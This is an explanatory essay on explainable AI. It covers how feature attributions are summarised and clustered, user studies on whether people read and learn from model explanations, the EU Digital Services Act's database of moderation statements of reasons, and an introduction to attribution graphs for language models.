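The simplest way to condense thousands of feature attributions is to average them. Suppose a feature adds 0.4 to the score in half the cases and subtracts 0.4 in the rest. Its average is 0, as if the model never used it. Software therefore usually averages the absolute values, which gives 0.4. This shows that the feature matters but not that it raises some scores and lowers others. Two explanations, one from each half, would show both effects.

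The mean absolute value also doesn't show how many cases a feature affects. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on the same census data and found that capital gains ranked third by this measure, with an average of 0.73, but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth but had the second-largest range between their highest and lowest attributions, because they had an extreme effect on a few people.

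They suggested showing developers four rankings side by side: the mean absolute value, the full range, the range without the top and bottom 5% of attributions, and how often a feature is in the top three. These would reveal the difference between capital gains and working hours. However, none of them shows whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. For example, a feature whose attributions vary from −0.4 to +0.4 has the same range as one whose attributions vary from 0 to +0.8.

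Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten developers, all of whom used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. Some already knew about the problems. In a second study, seven of the ten described what a model had learned, first after seeing the usual ranking and again after seeing all four. The extra rankings made them less certain of their first answers. Five of the seven talked about looking for features on which the rankings disagreed, and one found that capital gains ranked high because of outliers in the data. Another, working with medical records, noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible and probably came from missing or mistyped values.

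Those discoveries are useful, and the lower confidence was probably justified. But the developers worried about how long it would take to compare four rankings, and one said that people in industry often don't have time to look beyond the first. Four rankings are far fewer than thousands of explanations, so this suggests that even a good summary can be too long for someone who has been content with one chart.

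Averaging explanations within groups loses less information than averaging them all together. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) compares a single average for all the utterances in a dataset with separate averages for each type of utterance, such as a question or a request. The separate averages were more relevant to the model's individual predictions in every setting tested.

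### How clustering can expose a rare fault

An auditor may care less about typical cases than about the few in which the model relies on something it shouldn't. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues looked for such cases by clustering explanations. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's reactions.

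The researchers studied two image classifiers, an older Fisher vector classifier and a deep neural network, on a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 80% and 82%. But about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom edge, and the older classifier, unlike the neural network, had learned to rely on it. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it labelled the car a horse.

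The explanations were heatmaps, which give each pixel a number for its contribution to the output. The software computes these numbers by working backwards through the classifier's layers from its score. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. The pixels' numbers add up to the original score, much as SHAP's attributions account for a loan applicant's score.

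Lapuschkin and colleagues then shrank each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 squares and linked it to the most similar heatmaps. The links form one connected mass if the classifier treats all horse photographs in much the same way, and separate clumps with few links between them if it uses several distinct strategies. Spectral clustering, a standard calculation on the network of links, estimates the number of clumps and finds which photographs belong to each. For the older classifier, it found four: one of horses and riders, one of hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and two of copyright tags, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs instead of the heatmaps did not separate out the tags, which occupy only a few pixels.

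Researchers had already noticed the tag while looking through individual heatmaps. The better evidence for clustering is a fault in the neural network that they had missed. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue strips of sky, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 types of object without seeing this. The clusters drew attention to it, and changing the padding lowered the network's scores for aeroplanes.

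A search for maximum coverage could easily miss such faults. Suppose a classifier labels 2,000 photographs as horses, and relies on a tag in 40 of them. An explanation based on the tag can add at most 40 cases, or 2% of coverage, so the search would choose any explanation that adds 41 or more before it. A user who asks for five explanations would probably not see it.

Asking for more explanations may not help either. The tagged photographs also show horses, so a surrogate based on the shape of a horse may predict nearly the same scores for them as the classifier does. The photographs then count as covered, even though the classifier relied on the tag. The tag explanation adds no further coverage, so the greedy search has no basis for choosing it. Clustering avoids this because it compares the reasons for the outputs instead of the outputs themselves.

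Submodular pick would probably do better than ExplainReduce here, because it rewards explanations that show new features. The square root in its formula also helps rare features. If the tag has a weight of 0.5 in 40 photographs, its importance is √20, or about 4.5. A feature with the same weight in 1,000 photographs has an importance of √500, or about 22, so it is only five times as important despite appearing in 25 times as many photographs. The tag therefore has a reasonable chance of being shown once the chosen explanations cover the common features. The software would first have to recognise the tag as the same feature in every photograph, and Ribeiro and colleagues left open how best to do this for images.

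Averaging the heatmaps might have worked too, at least for the horses. The older classifier's average heatmap for horses is brightest along the bottom and in the lower left corner, because the tag is nearly always there. Clustering also depends on position, since the same tag formed two clusters because the photographs had different shapes. A tag that appeared in a different place each time might not form a cluster.

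Someone also has to decide whether the model's strategy in each cluster is acceptable, which may take specialist knowledge. In medical imaging, the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes models that rely on hospital identifiers and properties of particular scanners. A copyright tag is obviously irrelevant to whether a picture shows a horse, but a radiologist may have to examine many scans to tell whether a bright patch comes from a disease or from the scanner.

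## Experiments on whether people read and learn from explanations

Choosing, merging and clustering explanations all leave fewer to read, which saves time only if people would have read the full set. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* began as a comparison of different ways of presenting explanations, on the assumption that people would read them. It found that most participants weren't reading them closely.

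### Skipped explanations

The analysis covers 283 people recruited online. Each looked at the records of 15 Portuguese university students, including grades, family background and debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which facts had counted for and against it, shown either as colours in the table, a bar chart or written text.

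In the second round of the study, the researchers tested whether people read the explanations by hiding an instruction in one of them. The instruction was to pick the wrong answer, which contradicted both the student's record and the AI's suggestion. Among people who passed an ordinary attention test, 87% failed this one. People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

The hidden test was in the easiest of the 15 tasks, and everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer, which the AI then confirmed. The researchers concluded that people probably skip the details when a task is easy and the advice doesn't surprise them. The timings support this, since people took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. But the 87% comes from a single case where people had little reason to read on, so it probably overstates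 how often they skip explanations in general. Some people may also have read the odd instruction and assumed it was a mistake.

Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestions. The suggestions were right in 11 of the 15 cases, so someone who accepted all of them would have scored 73%. Explanations were meant to help people beat that score by showing them when to disagree with the AI, but overall they did not.

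People took longest when they saw the written text, about four times as long as with no explanation, and it was also the most persuasive. Among people with no experience of AI who saw the text and disagreed with the AI, 77% switched to its answer when it was right and 73% when it was wrong.

If people read selectively, multiplying the number of explanations by a fixed reading time overstates the load. Suppose an analyst agrees with the model on 80% of 2,000 cases, and spends 30 seconds on an explanation when she disagrees but only 16 when she agrees. She would read for 10.4 hours, compared with 16.7 if she spent 30 seconds on every explanation. But she reads less carefully when she and the model agree, and in some of those cases both are wrong.

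### Whether checking is worth the effort

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) draws on behavioural economics to argue that people skip explanations because they weigh the effort of a strategy against its benefits. Someone given an AI suggestion can accept it, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check it. On this account, the explanation will change what they do only if using it to check the suggestion takes clearly less effort than doing the task.

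In five experiments with 731 people, overreliance (accepting an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong) depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. In an earlier experiment with 340 people, which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reported in *When Do XAI Methods Work*, explanations reduced overreliance on hard tasks but not on easy ones. This could be why many other studies found no benefit from explanations. It is also consistent with the case of the fraud analysts, who still had to investigate a payment after reading why the model had scored it as risky.

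The account also suggests what might happen in a long queue. Suppose a model is wrong in one case in 20, and catching an error saves ten minutes of later work. Checking a case then saves 30 seconds on average, if the analyst spots every error. An explanation that takes 20 seconds to check is worth reading. If the model improves until it is wrong in only one case in 100, the average saving falls to six seconds, and she would do better to accept its outputs unread. (Rare errors can still justify the reading if each one is costly enough, as a missed break-in can be.)

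A backlog gives people more reason to skip explanations, because 20 seconds spent on one case can't be spent on another that may contain a worse error. People should therefore skip more explanations as the queue grows, even if each one is as clear as before. This prediction is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, because they varied difficulty and pay rather than the number of cases waiting.

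Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, propose that people rarely think hard about each suggestion and explanation, and instead develop rules of thumb about when to follow the AI. An analyst might, for example, learn to accept every score above a certain level. Clearer explanations would then have little effect, because she would not be looking at them.

Leaving out part of an explanation can get people to engage with it. In the experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people had to find the shortest path through a network and another 210 had to correct short texts. They were given a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. This result is slightly awkward for the cost-benefit account, because an incomplete explanation should be harder to check.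 It also means that a shorter explanation may take more thought, so cutting words doesn't necessarily save time.

### Effects that change with repeated use

An analyst may see 15 explanations early in a workday, which may be as many as a participant sees in an entire online experiment. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions. Only 51 of those trials dealt with the possibility that people behave differently as they get used to the help.

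They divide the effect of the help at a given time into two parts:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose that on day 60, analysts who have never had the software make the right decision in 70% of cases, those using it for the first time in 78%, and those who have used it every day in 71%. The immediate effect is the difference between first-time users and analysts without the software, or +8 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference between daily users and first-time users, or −7 points. An experiment on first-time users would therefore measure a gain of eight points, although by day 60 the daily users are only one point more accurate than analysts without the software.

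A short experiment may also underestimate the benefit of explanations, because software may slow people down at first and help them once they have learned to use it. Wang and Baiocchi define a separate skilling effect for what happens when the help is taken away. If the daily users lost the software on day 60 and got 67% right, the skilling effect would be −3 points, which would suggest that relying on it had made them worse at the job.

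Even a long trial can mislead if it switches the help on and off at random from case to case. In Wang and Baiocchi's simple model of alert fatigue, the chance that a person follows a recommendation is

q₀ + β₁ + β₂S

where q₀ is how often she would have agreed with it anyway, β₁ is the immediate effect of seeing it, and S is a running average of how often she has recently seen wrong recommendations. Fatigue makes β₂ negative. Take β₂ = −0.2 and an algorithm that is wrong a quarter of the time. If she sees every recommendation, S settles around 0.25 and she follows five percentage points fewer of them. Her accuracy drops by 2.5 points, because she loses some good advice but also avoids some bad advice. If the trial shows her only half the recommendations, S settles around 0.125 and her accuracy drops by only 1.25 points. The trial therefore makes the software look 1.25 points better than it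 would be in daily use.

That is a small bias, and the model is about recommendations rather than explanations. It also assumes that people quickly find out which recommendations were wrong, but the fraud analysts in the experiments did not. Still, the same distinction applies to reading explanations. An analyst who reads every explanation in her first week may only glance at them by her tenth, and a one-hour experiment cannot detect this change.

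Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning some people to have the help throughout and some never to have it, while others gain or lose it at staggered dates. Researchers can then estimate each effect separately, but in Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of alert fatigue, the design needed more than 5,800 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than the case-by-case trial, even with the strongest fatigue they tried. A small company could instead give explanations to half its analysts for several months and compare the two halves. With so few people, the estimate would be rough and would not separate habituation from the immediate effect, but it would at least cover the right period.

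### One counterfactual for five cases

If people do read explanations, they might learn more when similar cases share one. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, got this idea from dairy farmers who were trying out software that predicts udder infections. A farmer may get the same warning for five similar cows. With separate counterfactuals, she might read that one cow would have been healthy with a white-cell count of 19 and another with 74, even though a count of 54 would have changed the prediction for all five. The farmers thought they would learn more about the herd from a shared figure.

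The software starts with one case and the four most similar cases that have the same prediction. It computes an ordinary counterfactual for each of the five and finds which features these counterfactuals change most often. Then it takes values for those features from real cases with the opposite prediction, substitutes them into all five cases and counts how many predictions change. It keeps the values that change the most predictions.

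In an example about predicting income, the shared explanation is that Tom, Mary and Joe would each have earned over $50,000 if they had worked 50 hours a week. According to his own counterfactual, Joe needed to work only 45. The shared figure makes the pattern easier to see, but it overstates the smallest change Joe needed to make.

Warren and colleagues tested whether people learn from such explanations by asking 207 participants to predict a model's outputs on census data. In the training phase, participants made predictions for 40 people (eight groups of five) and saw the model's answer and an explanation after each one. The explanations were separate counterfactuals, group counterfactuals, or group counterfactuals with a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. In the test phase, participants made predictions for 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

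| Measure | Separate | Group | Group with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the test phase | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Improvement since training | 1.9 points | 4.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction, sum of eight ratings | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust, sum of eight ratings | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

A gain of 2.3 percentage points is modest, about one more correct answer out of 40. Warren and colleagues call the gains "modest but definite", but "definite" is too strong, because none of the measures differed significantly between the three conditions in the standard comparison. The claim depends on a separate test of whether scores rise in a predicted order, from the separate condition to the group condition to the group condition with a hint. That test was significant for accuracy, but average accuracy was highest in the group condition without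 the hint, which doesn't fit that order. The researchers suggest that participants had little room to improve, as they got about 80% right from the start.

Participants in every condition still saw 40 explanations, and the group versions repeated the same target values. The experiment therefore tested whether repetition makes a pattern easier to learn, not whether people can manage with eight explanations instead of 40.

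The most useful finding for a long queue may be that participants tended to be more accurate on groups whose members appeared closer together. The software shuffled the 40 training cases, so the distance between members varied from group to group. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.69 for group counterfactuals with the hint, −0.38 for group counterfactuals without it and −0.43 for separate counterfactuals. With only eight groups, these correlations could easily be due to chance. But if the effect is real, it seems to occur even when every case has its own explanation, so a company could get the benefit by sorting its queue to put similar cases together.

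### Explanations for cohorts

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, seek a middle ground between local and global explanations by giving one feature attribution for each group of similar cases, which they call a cohort explanation. In their example, a model predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have had it. A global explanation would show that age matters more. Explanations for three separate cohorts show that both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, that only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with few, and that neither matters much for older patients, whose predictions would change only with a large change in either feature.

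The software tries to minimise

(1/n) Σⱼ Σ_{x∈Xⱼ} ‖ω(Xⱼ, x) − eⱼ‖² + λ √max((k − k*)/n, 0)

The first part measures how far each patient's attribution, ω(Xⱼ, x), is from eⱼ, the average for her cohort Xⱼ. The second part penalizes using more cohorts (k) than the user asked for (k*). Asking for one cohort with a large penalty λ gives a global explanation, and asking for n cohorts, one per patient, gives local ones.

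LIME and SHAP often test a model on inputs unlike the case they are explaining, so an explanation for young patients may partly reflect how the model treats old ones. CohEx avoids this by computing each attribution from only the patient's own cohort. Changing the cohorts changes the attributions, so CohEx alternates between regrouping patients and recomputing attributions until the result stops improving.

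On a model of hourly bicycle rentals, CohEx's four cohort explanations were closer to the individual ones than those of three other methods, with an error of 0.32 compared with 0.48 to 1.16. But running CohEx again on the same data often produced different cohorts. On a scale where 0% is the similarity expected by chance and 100% means identical, its groupings averaged 44%, while one of the other methods scored 100%. An analyst who had learned the four cohorts would have to learn new ones after each run, unless the company kept the first set. The evaluation involved no users, so it is unclear whether people would learn more from four cohorts than from one global explanation or a few dozen local ones.

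### Explanations on request

Another remedy is to show each case's explanation only when someone asks for it. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik asked 16 people to act as private lenders and showed them a table of loan requests, coloured by SHAP values, with charts of how each feature usually affected the prediction. Written explanations appeared only when a participant hovered over part of the display.

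Participants found the display overwhelming at first, although several liked the written explanations. After exploring it for 10 to 15 minutes, they tried to predict the model's output for six loans, and six of the 16 participants did worse than random guessing. The table and charts were always visible and may have caused the trouble, and there was no comparison group, so this is not strong evidence against explanations on request. One participant wanted a short summary of each loan request, but each hidden text covered only one part of the display.

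In a more direct comparison, *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025), 44 people watched first-person videos of everyday activities while an AI assistant recommended actions on a simulated smartwatch, such as opening a playlist before a run. Each person tried four versions: one with no explanation, one that always showed a written explanation, and one that always showed four short items with icons, giving the wearer's goal, activity, location and a nearby object. The fourth showed these items automatically when the AI's confidence was low and otherwise hid them behind a button.

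All the explanations slowed people down. Compared with no explanation, the text added 4.6 seconds per decision, the icons that were always visible added 1.9, and the icons that were sometimes hidden added 2.7. Over 2,000 decisions, these delays would add up to about 2.6, 1.1 and 1.5 hours. Hiding explanations saved no time compared with always showing short ones. Thirty of the 44 participants disliked the extra effort of the version with the button, though 28 said they wanted more control over explanations. When the icons were always visible, people were more satisfied with the AI's recommendations and accepted more of them. Wang and colleagues warn that this extra trust may be superficial.

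The button might work better for an analyst whose explanations take 30 seconds to read than for someone glancing at four icons. If pressing it takes two seconds and she needs one explanation in five, she spends about 3.6 hours on explanations for 2,000 cases instead of 16.7. But she has to know which explanations she needs. People seem to look harder when the AI contradicts them, so an analyst who has made the same mistake as the model is unlikely to press the button. Showing explanations automatically when the model is uncertain helps with some of these cases, but not those where the model is confident and wrong.

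### Explanations that lower mental demand

Some explanations make a task easier. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) studied Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a machine's best settings by trying some, modelling the results and using the model to choose what to try next. They asked 213 people to adjust the settings of an imaginary egg cooker, such as the altitude and the egg's mass, until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. The software recommended a starting point, and people had five attempts per egg.

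Participants cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with them. Their success rate rose from 29% to 54%, and their average rating of mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 out of 100. Overall task load, which also includes time pressure and frustration, did not change significantly. The explanation's format (chart, set of rules or short text) made no significant difference.

These results count against the idea that any added explanation is a burden. However, the eggs without explanations always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure time, and three explanations per person are too few to cause the overload an analyst might face. The content of the explanations probably also mattered, because they listed the settings to leave alone and gave a range for each of the others, which left far fewer combinations to try.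 A fraud analyst would get comparable help from an explanation that named the two records to check, rather than one that listed the six features behind a score.

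## A statement of reasons for every content moderation decision in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms in the European Union to give affected users an explanation, called a statement of reasons (Council of the European Union, 2022). Platforms therefore have less choice than a company that can hide explanations behind a button, or drop them if its analysts don't read them. They now file more than 20 million statements of reasons a day in a public database.

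A statement of reasons cites the rule and the facts behind a decision. Unlike a post-hoc explanation from LIME or SHAP, it is not computed from a model's workings, so the case is not evidence about the fidelity of post-hoc methods. It does show what happens to explanations when nearly every outcome must have one.

### What a platform must tell the user

Article 17 of the Act applies to hosting services, which store material their users provide. They include web hosts, social networks, app stores and marketplaces. A hosting service must give the user a statement of reasons whenever it restricts her material because it considers the material illegal or contrary to its terms. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, stopping payments and suspending an account.

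Suppose a platform removes a video in which a cook reviews kitchen knives. The platform must tell her that it removed the video and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long. It must give the facts it relied on, including whether someone reported the video, and disclose any automated tools it used to find or judge it. It must cite the law or contract term that the video broke and explain why. It must also tell her how to contest the decision through the platform's own complaint system, an out-of-court settlement body or a court.

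The reasons must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, but the platform only has to disclose that it used automation, not how the software reached its result. If a classifier mistook the cook's knives for weapons, the platform could cite its weapons rule without mentioning the knives. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) describes the statements as justifications of decisions rather than explanations of how platforms made them.

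The Act requires no statement if the platform has no contact details for the user, if a court or public authority ordered the restriction, or if the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as spam from fake accounts. The spam exception probably prevents a great many statements that nobody would read.

Article 24(5) adds a second duty for online platforms, the hosting services that spread users' material to the public. They must send their statements without undue delay to the European Commission, which publishes them in a database. Small companies are exempt from this duty but must still inform their users. Platforms must remove personal data before sending the statements. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the database also leaves out the moderated material and the user's options for contesting the decision. Platforms' software can submit up to 100 statements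 at a time.

### Twenty-one million statements a day

On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each statement and worked 1,760 hours a year would need about 6,000 years to read them all. Keeping up with new statements at that pace would take about 12,000 full-time readers.

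Many of the statements concern product listings rather than anyone's opinions. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping submitted 52.2% of them, TikTok 17.1% and Amazon 10.8%. Google Shopping's most common objection was to promotional text over product pictures. Products probably still make up much of the total, since the database's front page lists unsafe or prohibited products and faulty consumer information among the three most common violations.

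Like the loan applicants, each user reads only her own statements. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. They divided each platform's total by its monthly users in the EU and found 2.0 statements per user on Pinterest, 0.95 on TikTok, 0.70 on Facebook and 0.11 on YouTube. At ten seconds per statement, the average Pinterest user would spend 20 seconds reading statements in six months, and the average YouTube user about one second.

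We can learn little about sellers from these averages. A shop that lists 40,000 products might have promotional text on 2,000 of its pictures. If it received a separate statement for each picture, the person handling them would be in much the same position as an analyst with a queue. She would be better off with one statement and a list of the pictures.

### One sentence for millions of decisions

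The Commission's form allows up to 5,000 characters for the facts behind a decision. Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping filled this field with the same text in 99.5% of its statements. The text lists the kinds of information the company considers, such as product data, website quality and past violations. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote only that the decision followed from the company's own investigations. Facebook and Instagram used just two sentences between them, one for content that violated the terms of use and one for accounts that did.

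Infologic's engineers would have had 25 explanations for 2,000 incidents. Google Shopping used the same text for nearly all of the roughly 68 million decisions it reported in those ten days, which was possible because the text didn't describe any individual decision.

Other parts of the form can be more useful. Google Shopping also names the rule in its statements, such as "promotional overlay on image", so a seller knows what to fix. TikTok names categories such as harassment and bullying. But Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms of service every time. The field for a link to the relevant rule was empty in 99.9% of all the statements.

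Kaushal and colleagues argue that such generic wording may leave users unable to tell what they did wrong or to make a good case for reversing the decision. They studied only the public copies, so users may have received fuller notices shown beside the offending post. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, filed a complaint about Facebook's statements. It argues that a statement must clearly identify the restricted content and let the user understand the key facts.

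The number of decisions helps explain why platforms use templates. Google Shopping reported about 6.8 million decisions a day, and spending one minute writing an explanation for each would take about 114,000 hours of work daily.

But a template can leave blanks for specific details. AliExpress submitted about 650,000 statements in the same ten days, far too many to write by hand, and many of them gave specific reasons. One told a seller that the brand name chosen for a particular product was wrong. Most of these explanations were in Chinese, which limits their use to the European public. Booking.com submitted only about 5,000 statements and cited the same clause in all of them. Platforms use templates because they make so many decisions, but that doesn't explain why the templates contain so little detail.

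The form may encourage brevity. Of its 33 fields about content, 23 accept only values from a fixed list, and the facts field is the only free-text field that platforms must always complete. Fixed lists make statements easier to count and compare but leave less room for the details of a case.

Trujillo and colleagues describe earlier projects that tried to add the missing detail afterwards by using language models to match statements to passages in the platforms' terms. This could help a reader find the rule that probably applied, but it can't establish which rule the platform used.

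### What researchers learned by counting

Researchers have learned from the database mostly by counting statements rather than reading them. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements from eight social media platforms, covering the four months from the database's launch in September 2023. They found a pattern that no user could have discovered from her own statements. In 99% of cases, the restriction applied across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area, and only TikTok, YouTube and X reported restrictions that varied between countries.

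They also found that automated moderation was faster. TikTok relied more on people to find and judge the content it restricted only in France, and the median delay for that content was more than 30 days. Platforms may leave difficult cases to people, so this doesn't show that automation would have handled the same cases equally well.

Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8% of statements cited the platform's own terms and only 0.2% cited the law. This split partly reflects how platforms fill in the form, so it doesn't show that they rarely remove illegal material. Trujillo and colleagues note that LinkedIn and Pinterest report material under their own terms even when it also breaks the law. Snapchat, the only platform to use the field for such overlaps systematically, marked 28.9% of the actions based on its terms as also involving illegal content.

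The generic categories limit what counting can show. Pinterest labelled the content type of all its items "other", even though they can be images or videos. Facebook and Instagram used the same label for more than 75% of theirs, although they specified that these were accounts. The overall figures can also hide large differences between platforms, much as averaged feature attributions hide differences. In the second half of 2025, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation.

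The missing context is a bigger problem. The database contains neither the restricted post nor a link to it, so outsiders can't check whether a decision was right. Papaevangelou and Votta wanted to compare moderation across languages, because automated systems may work less well in languages with fewer speakers, but none of the eight platforms had reported the language of the content. Researchers can apply for access to the platforms' own data, but they can't make this comparison from the billions of public statements alone.

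### Conflicts with the platforms' own reports

Large platforms also publish summary reports on their moderation every six months. Since July 2025 these reports have had to follow a standard template that uses the same categories as the database. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), this makes it possible to look for mismatches on a large scale.

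Trujillo and colleagues did so for the second half of 2025. The table compares how many actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. This number should be about the same in both places.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
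| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |

For TikTok, X, Snapchat and users' content on YouTube, the reports contain almost 160 million more actions than the database. Some of the gap may be legitimate. For instance, platforms don't have to provide a statement when they remove deceptive commercial spam, but they may still count the removal in their reports. They may also count actions differently in the reports and the database. The gap makes it unsafe to treat the database as a complete record, but it doesn't prove that 160 million decisions went unexplained.

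The information about automation is also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked none of their statements as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of full automation but marked 99% of its statements as partly automated. X marked almost all of its decisions as manual but reported making them on the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The database's front page lists 43% of decisions as fully automated. If platforms are still labelling their statements this way, the true share is probably higher.

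Some statements also arrived late. The median delay between a decision and its appearance in the database was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X, compared with about one day for YouTube.

These conflicts are a reason to keep individual records, even if nobody reads most of them. A summary report is much easier to read than 170 million statements, but without the statements, researchers would have had nothing to check TikTok's total against.

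### Whether the statements help people contest decisions

The Act justifies individual explanations by the harm that a restriction can do to a user, including to her freedom of expression, so the legal case for them doesn't depend on researchers. The cook could not learn from a statistical summary why her video disappeared. Without a statement, a user might not know that a platform was showing her posts to fewer people (shadow banning).

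A user has at least six months to complain after a platform informs her of a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise the response, and the platform can't leave it entirely to software.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' complaint systems. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

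These are large numbers but a small share of all decisions. The database received about 13 million statements a day in November 2023 and 21 million a day in 2026. If the rate stayed between those levels, platforms made roughly 10 to 15 billion decisions in two years. Users would have appealed 1% to 2% of those decisions, and platforms would have reversed less than 1% of them. The true error rate could be much higher or lower, because many users with good grounds for an appeal may not file one, and platforms can wrongly reverse decisions.

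Appeals narrow down which decisions to review, a task too large for any team of analysts. Users appeal about 226,000 decisions a day, and nearly a third of these turn out to need changing. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 1,900 hours a day, or about 310 people spending six hours each. That is manageable across the whole industry, given that TikTok alone reported 5,827 moderators in 2023. But appeals catch a mistake only if a user notices it and cares enough to complain.

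It is much less clear that the reasons in the statements led to the reversals. The Commission credits the right to challenge decisions, and its figures don't compare users who received specific reasons with users who received generic ones. heise online's *50 million times right* likewise attributes the surge in complaints to the new procedures, though it also mentions the duty to explain decisions. Besides giving the reason, a statement tells the user about the decision and how to appeal it. Knowing that much may be enough for many people to appeal, especially since the Act says that complaint systems should not demand elaborate legal explanations.

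Figures for TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, support the same conclusion. According to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*, users challenged 16 million of these companies' removals in the second half of 2024, and 35% of the challenges succeeded. A year earlier, the companies' accounts of the facts were among the most generic in the database. Unless their wording had improved a lot since then, users won millions of appeals after getting little explanation for the removals.

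Specific reasons might still help users with a good case to argue it, and persuade those with a hopeless case not to appeal. A platform could test this by giving specific reasons to a random half of affected users, then comparing how many appeals each half made and how many succeeded. If the reasons helped, the half that received them should win a larger share of its appeals, even if it made fewer.

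Reasons probably matter more when a dispute goes to an outside body, where the user has to persuade someone who did not make the original decision. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Courthouse News reports that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received over 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, which is still far fewer than the number of appeals made to the platforms themselves.

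The complaint procedure may also affect the number of appeals more than the wording of the statements does. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission gave Meta four months to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Reporting had taken 11 to 20 clicks, and Meta must now make the tool accessible within two. If appeals increase after these changes, that will not be evidence that Meta's explanations have improved.

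## Explaining the outputs of language models one prompt at a time

A statement of reasons doesn't have to disclose how a platform's software reached its result. Some researchers are trying to find this out for language models by tracing the internal steps that lead from a prompt to the next word. Their explanations are far more detailed than a list of six influential features, and each takes hours rather than seconds to read.

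### How an attribution graph works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts one new token at a time. Its neurons are hard to label because most respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a surrogate model that reproduces the neurons' combined output with many parts called features. These are internal to the model, unlike the input features that LIME and SHAP use. Only a few are active at any time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "Dallas" or places in Texas.

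An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, and links that show how strongly it affects later features and the next token. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active s is on this prompt and w is the weight of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. The incoming links add up to the feature's total input, much as SHAP's attributions add up to a score.

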